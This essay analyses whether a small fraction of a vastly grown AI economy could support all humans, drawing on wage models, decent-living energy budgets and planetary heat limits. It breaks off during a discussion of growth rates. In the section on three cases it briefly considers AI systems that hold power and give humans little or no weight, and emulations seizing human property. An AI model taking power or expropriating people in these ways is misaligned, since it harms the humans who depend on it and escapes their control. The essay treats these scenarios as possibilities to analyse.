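# Whether a tiny fraction of an AI economy's output suffices for human flourishing

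## The argument and what it must establish

Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that humanity could retire at almost no cost. Suppose AI systems and robots come to do nearly all productive work, including building more of themselves, and output then grows many thousandfold. A very small part of that output might keep every human in comfort. People would no longer earn their living, but whoever controlled the machines would scarcely notice the expense of supporting them. Versions of the idea go back at least to the early 1990s, and it now comes up in debates about wages, taxes and what would happen if AI systems took power from humans.

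An AI economy is one in which AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work. The human budget is the absolute amount of energy, land and matter that humanity uses at a stated standard of living. The human share is the part of the AI economy's output or physical resources that goes to humans. A constant budget is a shrinking share of a growing economy, so the two measures can give very different impressions of the same future. The opportunity cost of reserving a resource is the value of its best alternative use. This is the relevant cost here because nobody has to manufacture sunlight or land.

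The argument runs in five steps:

1. Human needs are limited. Some finite human budget lets everyone live comfortably.
2. The AI economy becomes vast compared with that budget.
3. Supporting humanity therefore takes a tiny share of the AI economy, and the cost is tiny too.
4. Whoever controls the AI economy will pay a cost that small.
5. A life on that share is a good life.

Only premise 3 is arithmetic. The whole of today's world output would be 0.01% of an economy 10,000 times as large, so a humanity living ten times as well as it does now would take 0.1%. That division is hard to dispute, but concluding that the AI economy would lose little also requires assuming that giving up 0.1% of its resources reduces what it could otherwise achieve by about 0.1%.

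Premise 2 is a prediction about technology and growth. Premise 4 is a prediction about how voters, shareholders or AI systems will act, and no amount of growth determines whether it is true. Premise 1 is partly a prediction about what people will want and partly a choice of what standard to apply. Premise 5 is a value judgement, although facts about how people fare without work are relevant to it.

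Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish that support would be cheap. Premise 4 is needed to show that humans would have a secure claim to that support, and it must hold for as long as they depend on it. Premise 5 is needed to show that the support would be enough for a good life. A reader can accept any one of these conclusions and reject the other two, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from people who infer that support will arrive, or that it will be enough, because it is cheap.

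### Why people would need a share at all

Most adults now live on wages, or on transfers that governments finance largely by taxing wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models what happens to wages once machines can do everything. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do each kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. Compute here includes energy and, for physical work, control of machinery. The model assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

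In the simplest version, where the economy cannot keep growing without more of every kind of work, output settles into the form

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the compute in machines, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, machines and workers typically multiply one another's productivity. Afterwards they simply add up. A worker's wage converges to the cost of the compute that could replace that worker. No employer will pay more, because a machine would do the job for less, but the wage does not fall to zero either, because the compute has other uses and a human who does the job frees it for them.

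Labor's share of income is then H / (Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. If the total wage bill is 100 and machine compute equals the human equivalent, output is 200 and workers receive half. If machine compute is a thousand times the human equivalent, output is 100,100 and workers receive about 0.1%, but the wage bill is still 100. The model therefore does not imply that wages tend to zero, though people often misread the result that way. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, drew the better lesson that surviving automation is different from sharing in growth.

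Labor's share could become very small. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all present computers, and perhaps 10^54 for the long run. At the high estimate, ten billion brains have a capacity of 10^28, which caps labor's eventual share at one part in 10^26. By the same estimates, the world's computers still have far less capacity than its brains, so nearly all of the decline lies ahead.

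People may keep doing some jobs. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, and suggests hospitality, the arts and judicial work as possible examples. The wage ceiling still applies to these jobs, because firms would automate them if they paid more than the compute that could replace the workers costs.

Restrepo also derives the more optimistic result that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers withdrew into a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn the old wage. If that wage were higher than the new one, their withdrawal would raise total output, which no rearrangement can do in an efficient market. So the new wage must be at least as high as the old one.

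The proof covers only total wages, so particular workers can still lose, and its baseline is an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might well leave workers worse off. The proof also assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them.

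Restrepo and Barnett (2025) disagree mainly over that last point. Barnett's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard production function that includes land, Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where L is labor (human or artificial), K is capital, W is land and the exponents sum to 1. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of k while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of k^(−c) and land rents rise by a factor of k^(1−c). With c = 0.1 and k = 1,000, wages halve and rents rise about 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology (a larger A) raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much land an hour's pay can rent.

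Barnett expects innovation to hold wages up for a while, perhaps many years after AGI arrives, but not once technology approaches its physical limits. In an economy of humans alone, if wages fell below subsistence, hunger would eventually shrink the workforce and push them back up. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running the machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Comparative advantage implies that humans and machines both gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will earn enough to eat. Barnett guesses that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

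These are guesses, and Restrepo's reply on land is somewhat persuasive, since wages and land rents together should still rise even where land is scarce. But that mainly helps people who own land. On both accounts, a person with only labor to sell gets little or nothing from growth, and on Barnett's, that person may not earn enough to live on. Barnett does not predict mass starvation, because people could draw on dividends, government welfare or charity, and a human share of output would have to come through these.

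### Early versions: pensions and portfolios

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a route through the tax system. He reasoned that if robots make everything and buy nothing, money piles up in the robot industries and never returns to customers, until in the extreme case warehouses fill with goods that no one can afford. Dividends solve this for shareholders. Everyone else, Moravec thought, would refuse to be lorded over by hereditary capitalists and would vote to change the system.

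James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself suggested expanding social security. Governments would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and keep lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

Moravec expected taxes to be a robot company's largest expense in the middle of the 21st century, and expected most of its revenue to come from human customers. The human share in this scheme becomes tiny only later, when superintelligent machines grow without limit in space, where Moravec wanted to keep them because he thought them too dangerous for Earth. Premise 4 holds in his world because humans keep the political power to secure their pensions. He specified that robots never get the vote, that designers build obedience to human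 law into the robot corporations, and that the main job of voters becomes defending their own retirement benefits.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) relies on property more than on votes. It considers emulations, or uploads, which are working copies of human brains run on computers. Anyone could copy a skilled emulation as fast as factories could build hardware for it, and competition between copies would drive wages down, for ordinary humans too. Total wealth would still rise, counting the market value of everything, including land, company stock and the emulations' earning power. In principle, everyone could be better off. A person with a fair share of each kind of asset could stop working and still grow richer as a rentier, someone who lives on income from property.

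For everyone to gain, Hanson argued, ordinary people would have to own shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and a large part of the emulations' wages would have to go to repaying those loans. People whose wealth consists mostly of their own earning power, or of a house, might lose. If voters demanded a remedy, Hanson advised politicians to tax emulations and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology, but admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains. Hanson also acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. People who did not want mass copying were told to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining fraction of both population and wealth. The claim that everyone could gain is therefore about absolute amounts, and is compatible with a steadily falling human share.

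### The Hanson-Caplan exchange

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued with him about that lineage for several years. Hanson holds that in the long run population grows faster than the economy, which brings most incomes down to subsistence. Caplan replied in *Good News About Subsistence* (2009) that a family that has few children and invests its savings in land and capital can stay rich for as long as it likes. Other families will increasingly outnumber it, but that doesn't mean it has to die out.

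In 2011 Hanson and Caplan came close to agreement. Hanson wrote in *On Clark And Caplan* that the tiny fraction of future people who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of humanity's descendants, by which he meant machines, would live near subsistence. He thought this mostly a good thing. Caplan, at Econlib (2011), summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon expected growing populations to bring growing wealth, while Thomas Malthus expected them to bring poverty. Humans would escape the robots' fate because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots.

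The slogan hides an assumption about who owns capital. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out that Caplan had described plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, which leaves a human without capital at subsistence. This seems right, and it means that the comfortable minority in the Hanson-Caplan picture is made up of owners, and includes all humans only if all humans own something.

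The two returned to the subject when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, about a society of emulations. In a review at Econlib (2016), Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginalized. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, however few of them sat on company boards. In an exchange that Caplan published at Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that many people mind losing their place at the center of events, even when they understand that humans could for a while own most of the emulation economy. Caplan found this silly. Both men accept that humans could be wealthy, so their disagreement is over premise 5.

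Caplan's other objection is to premise 4. Emulations would run so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40%. That follows if roughly 100 generations fit into a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is about 0.39. The 0.5% is an illustration, not an estimate, but even a risk a hundred times smaller would add up to about 40% over a century, provided the risk stays constant and each generation's choice is independent.

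Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and only for the year or two that he expected the era of emulations to last. He argued that emulations might hesitate to rob humans if both relied on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan was not satisfied. He did not fear the outcome himself, because he expected people to select emulations for docility, but he thought disaster followed from Hanson's own premises. To show that humanity could safely retire, the general argument must establish far more than a reasonable hope for a year or two.

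### Three cases that need separate treatment

Premise 4 means something different depending on whether humans own the machines or can tax them. Moravec and Hanson started from a world where at least one of these holds, but much of the later debate concerns worlds where neither does.

If humans own or tax the AI economy, humanity as a whole may hold nearly everything, and the open question is whether owners will support non-owners. Scott Alexander argues in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* that redistribution may shrink, because cheap AI labor removes one of the main forces that push governments to serve their citizens. But he also argues that the world may be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity lets the poor live splendidly. Ownership may also become more concentrated. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain in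 *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when capital is nearly useless without workers, faster saving by the rich lowers capital's share of income and raises wages. This limit on concentration disappears once capital can add value without labor.

In a second kind of world, AI systems hold the power and care a little about humans. Such a system supports humans if w × B is greater than C, where w is the weight it gives to human welfare, B is the benefit of the support to humans, and C is what the system gives up to provide it. When B is large and C is tiny, even a very small w is enough.

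Finally, AI systems might hold the power and give no weight to what happens to humans. Then w is zero, and the systems have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of output for their sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI enclosing the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he would barely miss it.

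People often apply evidence from one case to another. The survival of public pensions in rich democracies is relevant to a world of human ownership, but it is almost no evidence about how an indifferent AI would act. Likewise, Yudkowsky's comparison is no reason to doubt that human voters would tax robot companies. One case can also follow another in time, as in Caplan's calculation, where humans start out as owners and end up at the mercy of the emulations.

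### Income, wealth and physical resources

"A tiny share" can refer to money income, wealth or physical resources, and these shares can differ widely. Suppose an AI economy has a yearly income of 1,000,000 credits and uses 100,000 units of energy at 1 credit each. Humans own nothing but receive a pension of 10,000 credits a year. They spend 9,800 of it renting the land they live on and buy 200 units of energy with the rest. They therefore have 1% of the income, 0.2% of the energy and none of the wealth.

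The energy and the land determine whether people can eat and stay warm. The income figure determines this only at given prices. If AI firms bid land rents up by a tenth, the same land costs 10,780 credits and the pension no longer covers it, although the human share of income has not changed. The wealth figure shows what humans would have left if the payments stopped, which in this example is nothing.

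Now suppose the same people own their land outright, along with 200 units of energy a year, and the AI economy grows a thousandfold. Their share of the energy falls from 0.2% to 0.0002%, but they can still heat as many homes as before.

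## Estimating the energy, land and matter that people need

The safest units for the human budget are physical ones, such as watts, square metres and tonnes. Researchers who study poverty and climate change already have a method for estimating it in these units, which they used to study whether everyone could live decently without wrecking the climate. The method and most of the numbers also apply to an AI economy.

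### Building a budget from the bottom up

A bottom-up estimate starts from a list of the goods and services a person needs. The estimator gives each item a yearly quantity, multiplies it by the energy needed to supply one unit, and adds up the results:

energy per person = sum of (quantity × energy per unit)

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020), for example, allows each person 20 litres of hot water a day. Heating a litre takes 96 to 220 kilojoules, depending on the climate, so hot water takes 0.7 to 1.6 gigajoules (GJ) a year. Four kilograms of new clothes a year, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, add 0.4 GJ. The energy used to make buildings and machines counts too, spread over their lifetimes. If a person's 15 square metres of floor space took 45 GJ to build and the building lasts 60 years, the space adds 0.75 GJ a year.

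The main alternative is a top-down estimate, which starts from the energy used in countries where people live long and are well schooled. This overstates what people need, because it includes the waste of existing societies. Bottom-up estimates tend to be too low, because it is easier to forget an item than to count it twice.

Energy statistics measure either primary energy, which is fuel at its source, including what power stations lose as heat, or final energy, which is the fuel and electricity that reach users. Mixing the two can shift a budget by half. The world average is about 80 GJ of primary energy per person a year, but 55 GJ of final energy. Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2026), in *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience*, prefer final energy because statisticians convert wind, solar and hydropower into primary energy by inconsistent rules. The budgets below also use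 final energy. One GJ a year is a steady flow of about 32 watts.

### What the decent-living studies count

Most of these studies take their list from *Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017). Each item on the list must serve at least one basic need and must not harm anyone's ability to meet their own basic needs. It must also be either the only way to meet some need or the way that an overwhelming majority prefers in every country where people can get and afford it. Refrigerators meet the preference condition, since nearly every household in rich countries owns one. Alcohol would fail even if everyone wanted it, because it damages health.

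Millward-Hopkins and colleagues turned the list into quantities. Four people share a home of 60 square metres, kept at around 20°C, with a cooker, a fridge-freezer and one laptop. Each person has about 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day, and a phone from the age of ten. Each travels 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, with limited use of cars and planes. Everyone has access to hospitals and schools.

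Supplying all this with the most efficient technology available would take an average of 15.3 GJ per person per year, ranging from 13 to 18.4 GJ by country. Food and transport take about 3 GJ each, and housing, health care and hygiene about 1.5 GJ each. The rest goes to clothing, schooling, communications, shops, freight and the power system. For the nearly 10 billion people expected in 2050, the total would be 149 exajoules (EJ, a billion GJ) a year, less than 40% of what the world uses now.

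The 15 GJ estimate is quite sensitive to its assumptions. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues get 24 GJ per person if they assume smaller households, more meat, more flying and larger buildings, 26 GJ if they assume less advanced technology, and about 40 GJ if they assume both, which they still consider ambitious. An AI economy could presumably supply the efficient technology that the 15 GJ estimate assumes. It is much less clear that people in a very rich world would settle for 15 square metres and a quarter of a laptop each.

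Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, estimated a similar total of 156 EJ a year after 2040, plus 290 EJ over the years before then to build the missing infrastructure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Rao is an author of both papers and both build on the same framework. The papers also differ on transport, which is about a fifth of the total for Millward-Hopkins and colleagues but almost half for Kikstra and colleagues, according to the researchers' own summary in Carbon Brief, *Energy needed to eradicate poverty 'compatible with climate goals'* (2021). That summary also gives a range of 9 to 36 GJ per person across countries. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, reviewed 96 studies of this kind and found that estimates of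 transport needs vary the most.

The best-known summary figure comes from *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024), which concludes that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy the world now uses. That assumes 14.7 GJ per person and the best technology everywhere. With the technology now in common use, it would take 21.5 GJ per person, or 44% of present use. Hickel and Sullivan also say that everyone could have three times the decent standard within existing capacity. This is right if the standard takes 14.7 GJ per person, since three times that for everyone is 375 EJ and the world used 418 EJ in 2019. If it takes 21.5 GJ, the total is about 550 EJ, which is too much.

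These figures also assume that everyone gets the same amount. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, calculated how high average use must be for the poorest tenth of each country to reach the minimum. Their multipliers fit (1 + G) / (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone uses the same amount) to 1 (one person uses everything). At G = 0.2 the average must be 1.5 times the minimum, and at G = 0.5 three times. With present inequality within countries, a minimum of 22 GJ requires an average of 43 GJ, not far below the 55 GJ the world uses now. A human budget that just covers the minimum on average would therefore leave many people short unless everyone got an equal share.

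Rao and Min leave out political rights, self-esteem and status, and describe their list as necessary but not sufficient for well-being. Hickel and Sullivan acknowledge that science, the arts and most recreation would have to come out of the surplus. The energy totals also exclude the energy in food and the sunlight that grew it, an omission that matters only for people living away from Earth.

### Energy budgets for eight billion people

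| Standard of living | Power per person | Energy per person per year | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metabolism | 100 watts | 3.2 GJ | 0.8 terawatts |
| Decent living, most efficient technology | 485 watts | 15.3 GJ | 3.9 terawatts |
| Decent living, current technology | 700 watts | 22 GJ | 5.6 terawatts |
| World average today | 1.7 kilowatts | 55 GJ | 14 terawatts |
| Rich-country use | 10 kilowatts | 315 GJ | 80 terawatts |
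| Lavish use | 1 megawatt | 31,500 GJ | 8,000 terawatts |

A terawatt is a trillion watts. At any given standard of living, the totals are proportional to population.

A diet of about 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies 100 watts. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure to estimate that 800 gigawatts would keep every human body running. No known society has lived on so little energy. Even late-Palaeolithic foragers each used around 5 GJ a year, or 160 watts, including their cooking fires.

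Ten kilowatts per person is about the highest national average for energy use. The United States and Canada use somewhat over 200 GJ per person a year, or more than 6 kilowatts. Bento and colleagues propose that a person's energy use is excessive above 300 GJ a year, a limit they describe as generous.

Some billionaires already use energy at the lavish level. Bento and colleagues used other researchers' emissions figures to estimate the energy used by the mansions, yachts and aircraft of 20 billionaires in 2018. The average was 121,000 GJ, or nearly 4 megawatts. Yachts accounted for almost two-thirds of that, and homes for only about 4,000 GJ. Michael Bloomberg and Elon Musk used the least, at about 30,000 GJ each, or roughly 1 megawatt.

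The lavish budget is 10,000 times the metabolic one. Uncertainty about the efficiency of heat pumps or buses changes a row by only a factor of two or three, so the choice of living standard matters far more than any technical question. For the claim that everyone could live in comfort, 10 kilowatts per person is a reasonable central figure, and 1 megawatt per person is a useful test of whether the conclusion holds at much higher demand.

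### Land for food and housing

Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, roughly a third of Earth's land. That is 6,000 square metres for each of 8 billion people. In *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues estimate that decent living for the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 would have taken 22 million square kilometres with that year's diets and technology. Halving meat consumption, switching to clean electricity and replacing some driving with cycling would lower this only to 20 million. Even a modest standard of living needs a lot of land as long as food comes from ordinary farms.

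Other ways of making food could change this. The area that a person's food requires is

area = P / (S × e)

where P is the power in the food (100 watts), S is the average sunlight on a square metre, day and night (about 200 watts at a reasonably sunny site), and e is the fraction of that sunlight that people end up eating. Today's 6,000 square metres imply that e is about 0.008%. It is so low because much of the area is thin pasture, many fields stand bare for part of the year, and animals burn most of what they eat.

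Suppose solar panels turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, and factories use the electricity to grow edible microbes that store a fifth of its energy. Then e is 4%, and each person's food needs 12.5 square metres. For 8 billion people that is 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. The one-fifth is an illustrative assumption, and a diet needs more than calories. But even ten times that area would be only about 2% of today's farmland.

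Housing needs little land by comparison. Single-storey homes for 8 billion people, at 15 square metres per person, would cover 120,000 square kilometres. Large gardens, parks and open country would take far more, and people may well care more about these than about floor space.

### Materials

The world now uses about 12 tonnes of raw materials per person per year, counting ores, sand, gravel, timber, crops and fossil fuels. Hickel and Sullivan estimate that decent living requires 3.3 to 4.7 tonnes, or as little as 1.9 tonnes if everyone ate a vegan diet with potatoes in place of wheat and rice. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate 24 to 35 billion tonnes a year for the population of 2015, which is 3.3 to 4.8 tonnes each. The two estimates rest on closely related models, so their agreement isn't surprising. For 8 billion people, 3.3 to 4.7 tonnes each comes to 26 to 38 billion tonnes a year,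 compared with about 96 billion at today's average.

Vélez-Henao and colleagues count hospital and school buildings but not the equipment inside them, and they leave out data networks, so their totals are somewhat low. They also find that the tonnage depends heavily on technology. The same decent standard of living takes 3 tonnes per person in Ethiopia, which gets its electricity from hydropower, and 16 tonnes in South Africa. Electricity, mostly from fossil fuels, accounts for three-quarters of the South African total.

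Yearly tonnage is a poor guide to how much matter an AI economy would have to set aside for people, because most matter remains after use, while energy turns into waste heat. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that the buildings, vehicles and appliances needed for a decent standard of living contain 26 to 29 tonnes of material per person. If robots recycled nearly everything and lost 2% a year, the economy would supply most of this material once, then add only about half a tonne per person each year to maintain a stock of 28 tonnes.

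### Sustaining people or preserving Earth

The size of any human budget depends most on whether it reserves just enough to keep people comfortable or enough to keep Earth as a living planet, which takes vastly more resources. People often make this choice without noticing.

People could in principle live in built habitats, sealed structures that make their own air, light and food. The decent-living figures are too low for this because they exclude the energy needed to light crops, which the Sun supplies on Earth. If indoor crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, each person's 100 watts of food would take 10 kilowatts of light. Adding 10 kilowatts for rich-country living gives 20 kilowatts each, or 160 terawatts for 8 billion people.

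Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and a living planet needs nearly all of it. Losing 2% would cool the climate by about as much as doubling carbon dioxide warms it. Preserving Earth therefore takes roughly 1,100 times as much energy as keeping everyone in habitats at a rich-country standard, and over 200,000 times as much as their metabolism alone. Even the lavish budget of 8,000 terawatts is less than 5% of Earth's sunlight.

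The gap is even wider for matter. Earth has about 750 billion tonnes of mass per person. If a habitat needed 1,000 tonnes per person for structure, air, soil and radiation shielding, which is only a guess, housing everyone would take about a billionth of the planet's mass.

Yudkowsky points out that an AI could keep human bodies alive on a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared about people but not about Earth could therefore take the planet apart and still keep everyone comfortable. A promise to "support humanity" allows this unless it also mentions Earth.

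One intermediate option is to light 1% of Earth's surface, an area somewhat larger than the European Union, as brightly as today. This would take about 1,700 terawatts. But forests and lakes there would depend on machinery to do the work that oceans and atmosphere do now, and most of the planet's wildlife would be gone.

People also can't combine the most generous version of each option. If 8 billion people each used 1 megawatt on Earth's surface, from fusion or solar collectors in space, the waste heat would average about 16 watts per square metre, around four times the heating effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Most of this energy use would have to happen away from Earth, or Earth would need artificial cooling.

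The right budget depends on what people value, so quoting only one of the two favors one set of values over another. Someone who cares only about human comfort can accept the habitat figure. But that figure leaves out most of what is worth keeping for someone who thinks that oceans, wild animals and a home on Earth are part of human flourishing, or matter in their own right.

### Common errors

GDP is an unreliable measure of physical need, though it is often used as one. Hickel and Sullivan describe an estimate that raising every country to Denmark's average income would take at least a fourfold increase in world output. Yet the goods on the decent-living list need less than half of the energy the world already uses. Income can also rise while people become less able to meet their needs. In Indonesia, GDP per person grew by 66% between 1985 and 1998, but the share of people unable to afford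 basic necessities rose from 23% to 71% because the cost of those necessities rose faster than incomes. This is an extreme example, since 1998 was the worst year of the Asian financial crisis.

GDP can also understate the share of resources that people need. Suppose an AI economy produces 10,000 times today's output and gets 100 times as much value from each unit of energy. It would use 100 times as much energy as today. People living exactly as they do now would use 1% of that energy, even though today's output would be only 0.01% of the AI economy's output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies should judge AI development by whether there is enough for everyone within environmental limits, instead of by GDP growth. That calls for a physical measure, even if one rejects the paper's wider criticism of capitalism.

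Another error is to support a claim about flourishing with a survival budget. The 0.8 terawatts that keep bodies alive are about a fifth of the lowest decent-living estimate and 1% of rich-country use. The decent-living figures are often misused in the same way, though they were meant as a floor below which nobody should have to live.

Adding up quantities also assumes that any unit of a good can replace any other. This is true of hot water but not of Kyoto, the Ganges or the farm where someone's grandparents are buried, which an AI economy could not reproduce however much it built. Rao and Min's test excludes such places because an item must be the only way to meet a basic need or be wanted in every country, and a mountain sacred to one people is neither. A human budget should list these places separately, by name and area, because extra energy or floor space elsewhere can't make up for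 losing them.

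## Comparing human needs with the AI economy as it grows

The share of the AI economy that humans need is the human budget divided by the size of that economy, which could grow by a factor of trillions. The claim that humanity needs only a tiny share is therefore false at some stages of growth and true at others. The share is worth calculating for an economy confined to Earth, one that uses much of the Sun's output, and one that has spread to other stars.

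*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. This is higher than the 14 terawatts in the table of budgets because it measures primary energy, not final energy. It is a convenient human budget here because it would let 8 billion people live as they do now without any gain in efficiency.

AI accounts for very little of the world's energy use so far. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 50 gigawatts. Nachtrieb and Smith label all of this AI, although data centers also store files and stream video. Data centers' electricity use has been growing by about 15% a year, which would bring it to nearly 70 gigawatts by the end of 2026, still less than half a percent of all energy. Nachtrieb and Smith expect data centers to match the rest of the world's electricity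 use by about 2050, though their own growth rates (15% for data centers, 2.9% for electricity in general) put the date closer to 2060.

### An economy confined to Earth

For 20 terawatts to be 1% of the total, the total must reach 2,000 terawatts. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. If it comes from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, this is new heat, and Earth has to warm up until it radiates the same extra amount to space. The extra heat per square metre is

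F = P / A

where P is the power released (2 × 10^15 watts) and A is Earth's surface area (5.1 × 10^14 square metres). F comes to about 3.9 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has almost the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C. For comparison, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the heating from greenhouse gases at 2.7.

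Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, estimates much less warming, only 0.7°C from 1,700 terawatts of new heat. This seems too low because it leaves out feedbacks, such as more water vapor and less ice, that amplify any initial warming.

The less energy people use, the sooner their share of a growing economy becomes small. The lowest energy budget for decent living, about 4 terawatts, is 1% of an economy that releases 0.8 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, less than a third of the heating that greenhouse gases cause now. But for the rich-country level of 80 terawatts to be 1%, the economy would have to release 16 watts per square metre, and for today's 20 terawatts to be 0.1%, it would have to release 39. If people live at least as well as they do today, their share becomes tiny only after the economy has begun to threaten the human habitat or has moved off Earth.

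Measuring output instead of energy leads to a similar conclusion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Binder thinks this is possible within a decade or so of full automation. An AI economy producing ten times today's output would have nothing to spare after providing that standard of living, and one producing a hundred times today's output would still spend over a tenth of it on people.

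The heat calculation changes if the economy runs on sunlight that Earth already absorbs. A solar panel turns part of the light into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it, but the ground would have turned much of the same light into heat anyway. The panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers:

extra heat = S × (r_ground − r_panel)

where S is the average sunlight per square metre and r is the fraction that each surface reflects. Suppose S is 200 watts, and the panel reflects 10% of the light and delivers 40 watts of electricity. On bright desert that reflects 35%, it adds 50 watts of heat, or 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity. On dark sea that reflects 6%, it cools the planet slightly. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts for each watt delivered. Sunlight that collectors gather in space and beam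 down also counts as new heat, since it would otherwise have missed Earth.

Solar power on this scale need not overheat Earth, but it needs a lot of space. At 40 watts per square metre, 2,000 terawatts requires 50 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of all today's farms and pastures, or about a seventh of the ocean. The researcher Carl Shulman has considered harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Harvesting 5% would supply about a million watts per person, and the 20 terawatts humanity uses today would be about 0.2% of the total. But panels like these would have to cover more than 40% of Earth's surface, or more than 20% if they were twice as efficient, so people would be competing with the AI economy for space.

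Looking at the wrong limit can lead people to overestimate how much growth Earth can take. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a "Kelvin limit", the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. This limit is about 22,000 times present energy use, while 2,000 terawatts is only 100 times present use. If all energy use grew at 15% a year, heating would match that from doubled carbon dioxide in 31 years and reach the Kelvin limit in 67.

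In the growth model of *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, where heat damages production, growth can continue indefinitely only if society does something about the heat, such as moving machines into space. Several technology companies already plan to put data centers in orbit for other reasons. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the main case for the idea is cheaper energy, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight.

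### How fast an AI economy could grow

World energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, which means it doubled about every 32 years. An AI economy might grow much faster. Building more factories today is of little use without more people to work in them, but if robots can do the work, factories can also make the workers. Growth then depends on how quickly the machine economy can copy all of its own parts. Shulman points out that some complex organisms can copy themselves in days, and suggests that a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate for machines.

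Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates the early doubling time using two methods, which both give roughly a year. The first starts from US manufacturers, which each year produce goods worth about half the value of their equipment and buildings. They could therefore replace their own capital in about two years, or sooner if factories ran day and night under better management. The second asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. A simple calculation gives five months, but the estimate rises because new factories cost more than rented space in old ones, and building them quickly costs more still.

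The most detailed estimate comes from Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It starts with US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each one holds. Binder uses them to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The calculation keeps today's production methods but replaces workers with robots and computer chips. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock except for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to those in the rows above it.

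| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Spending part of output on consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

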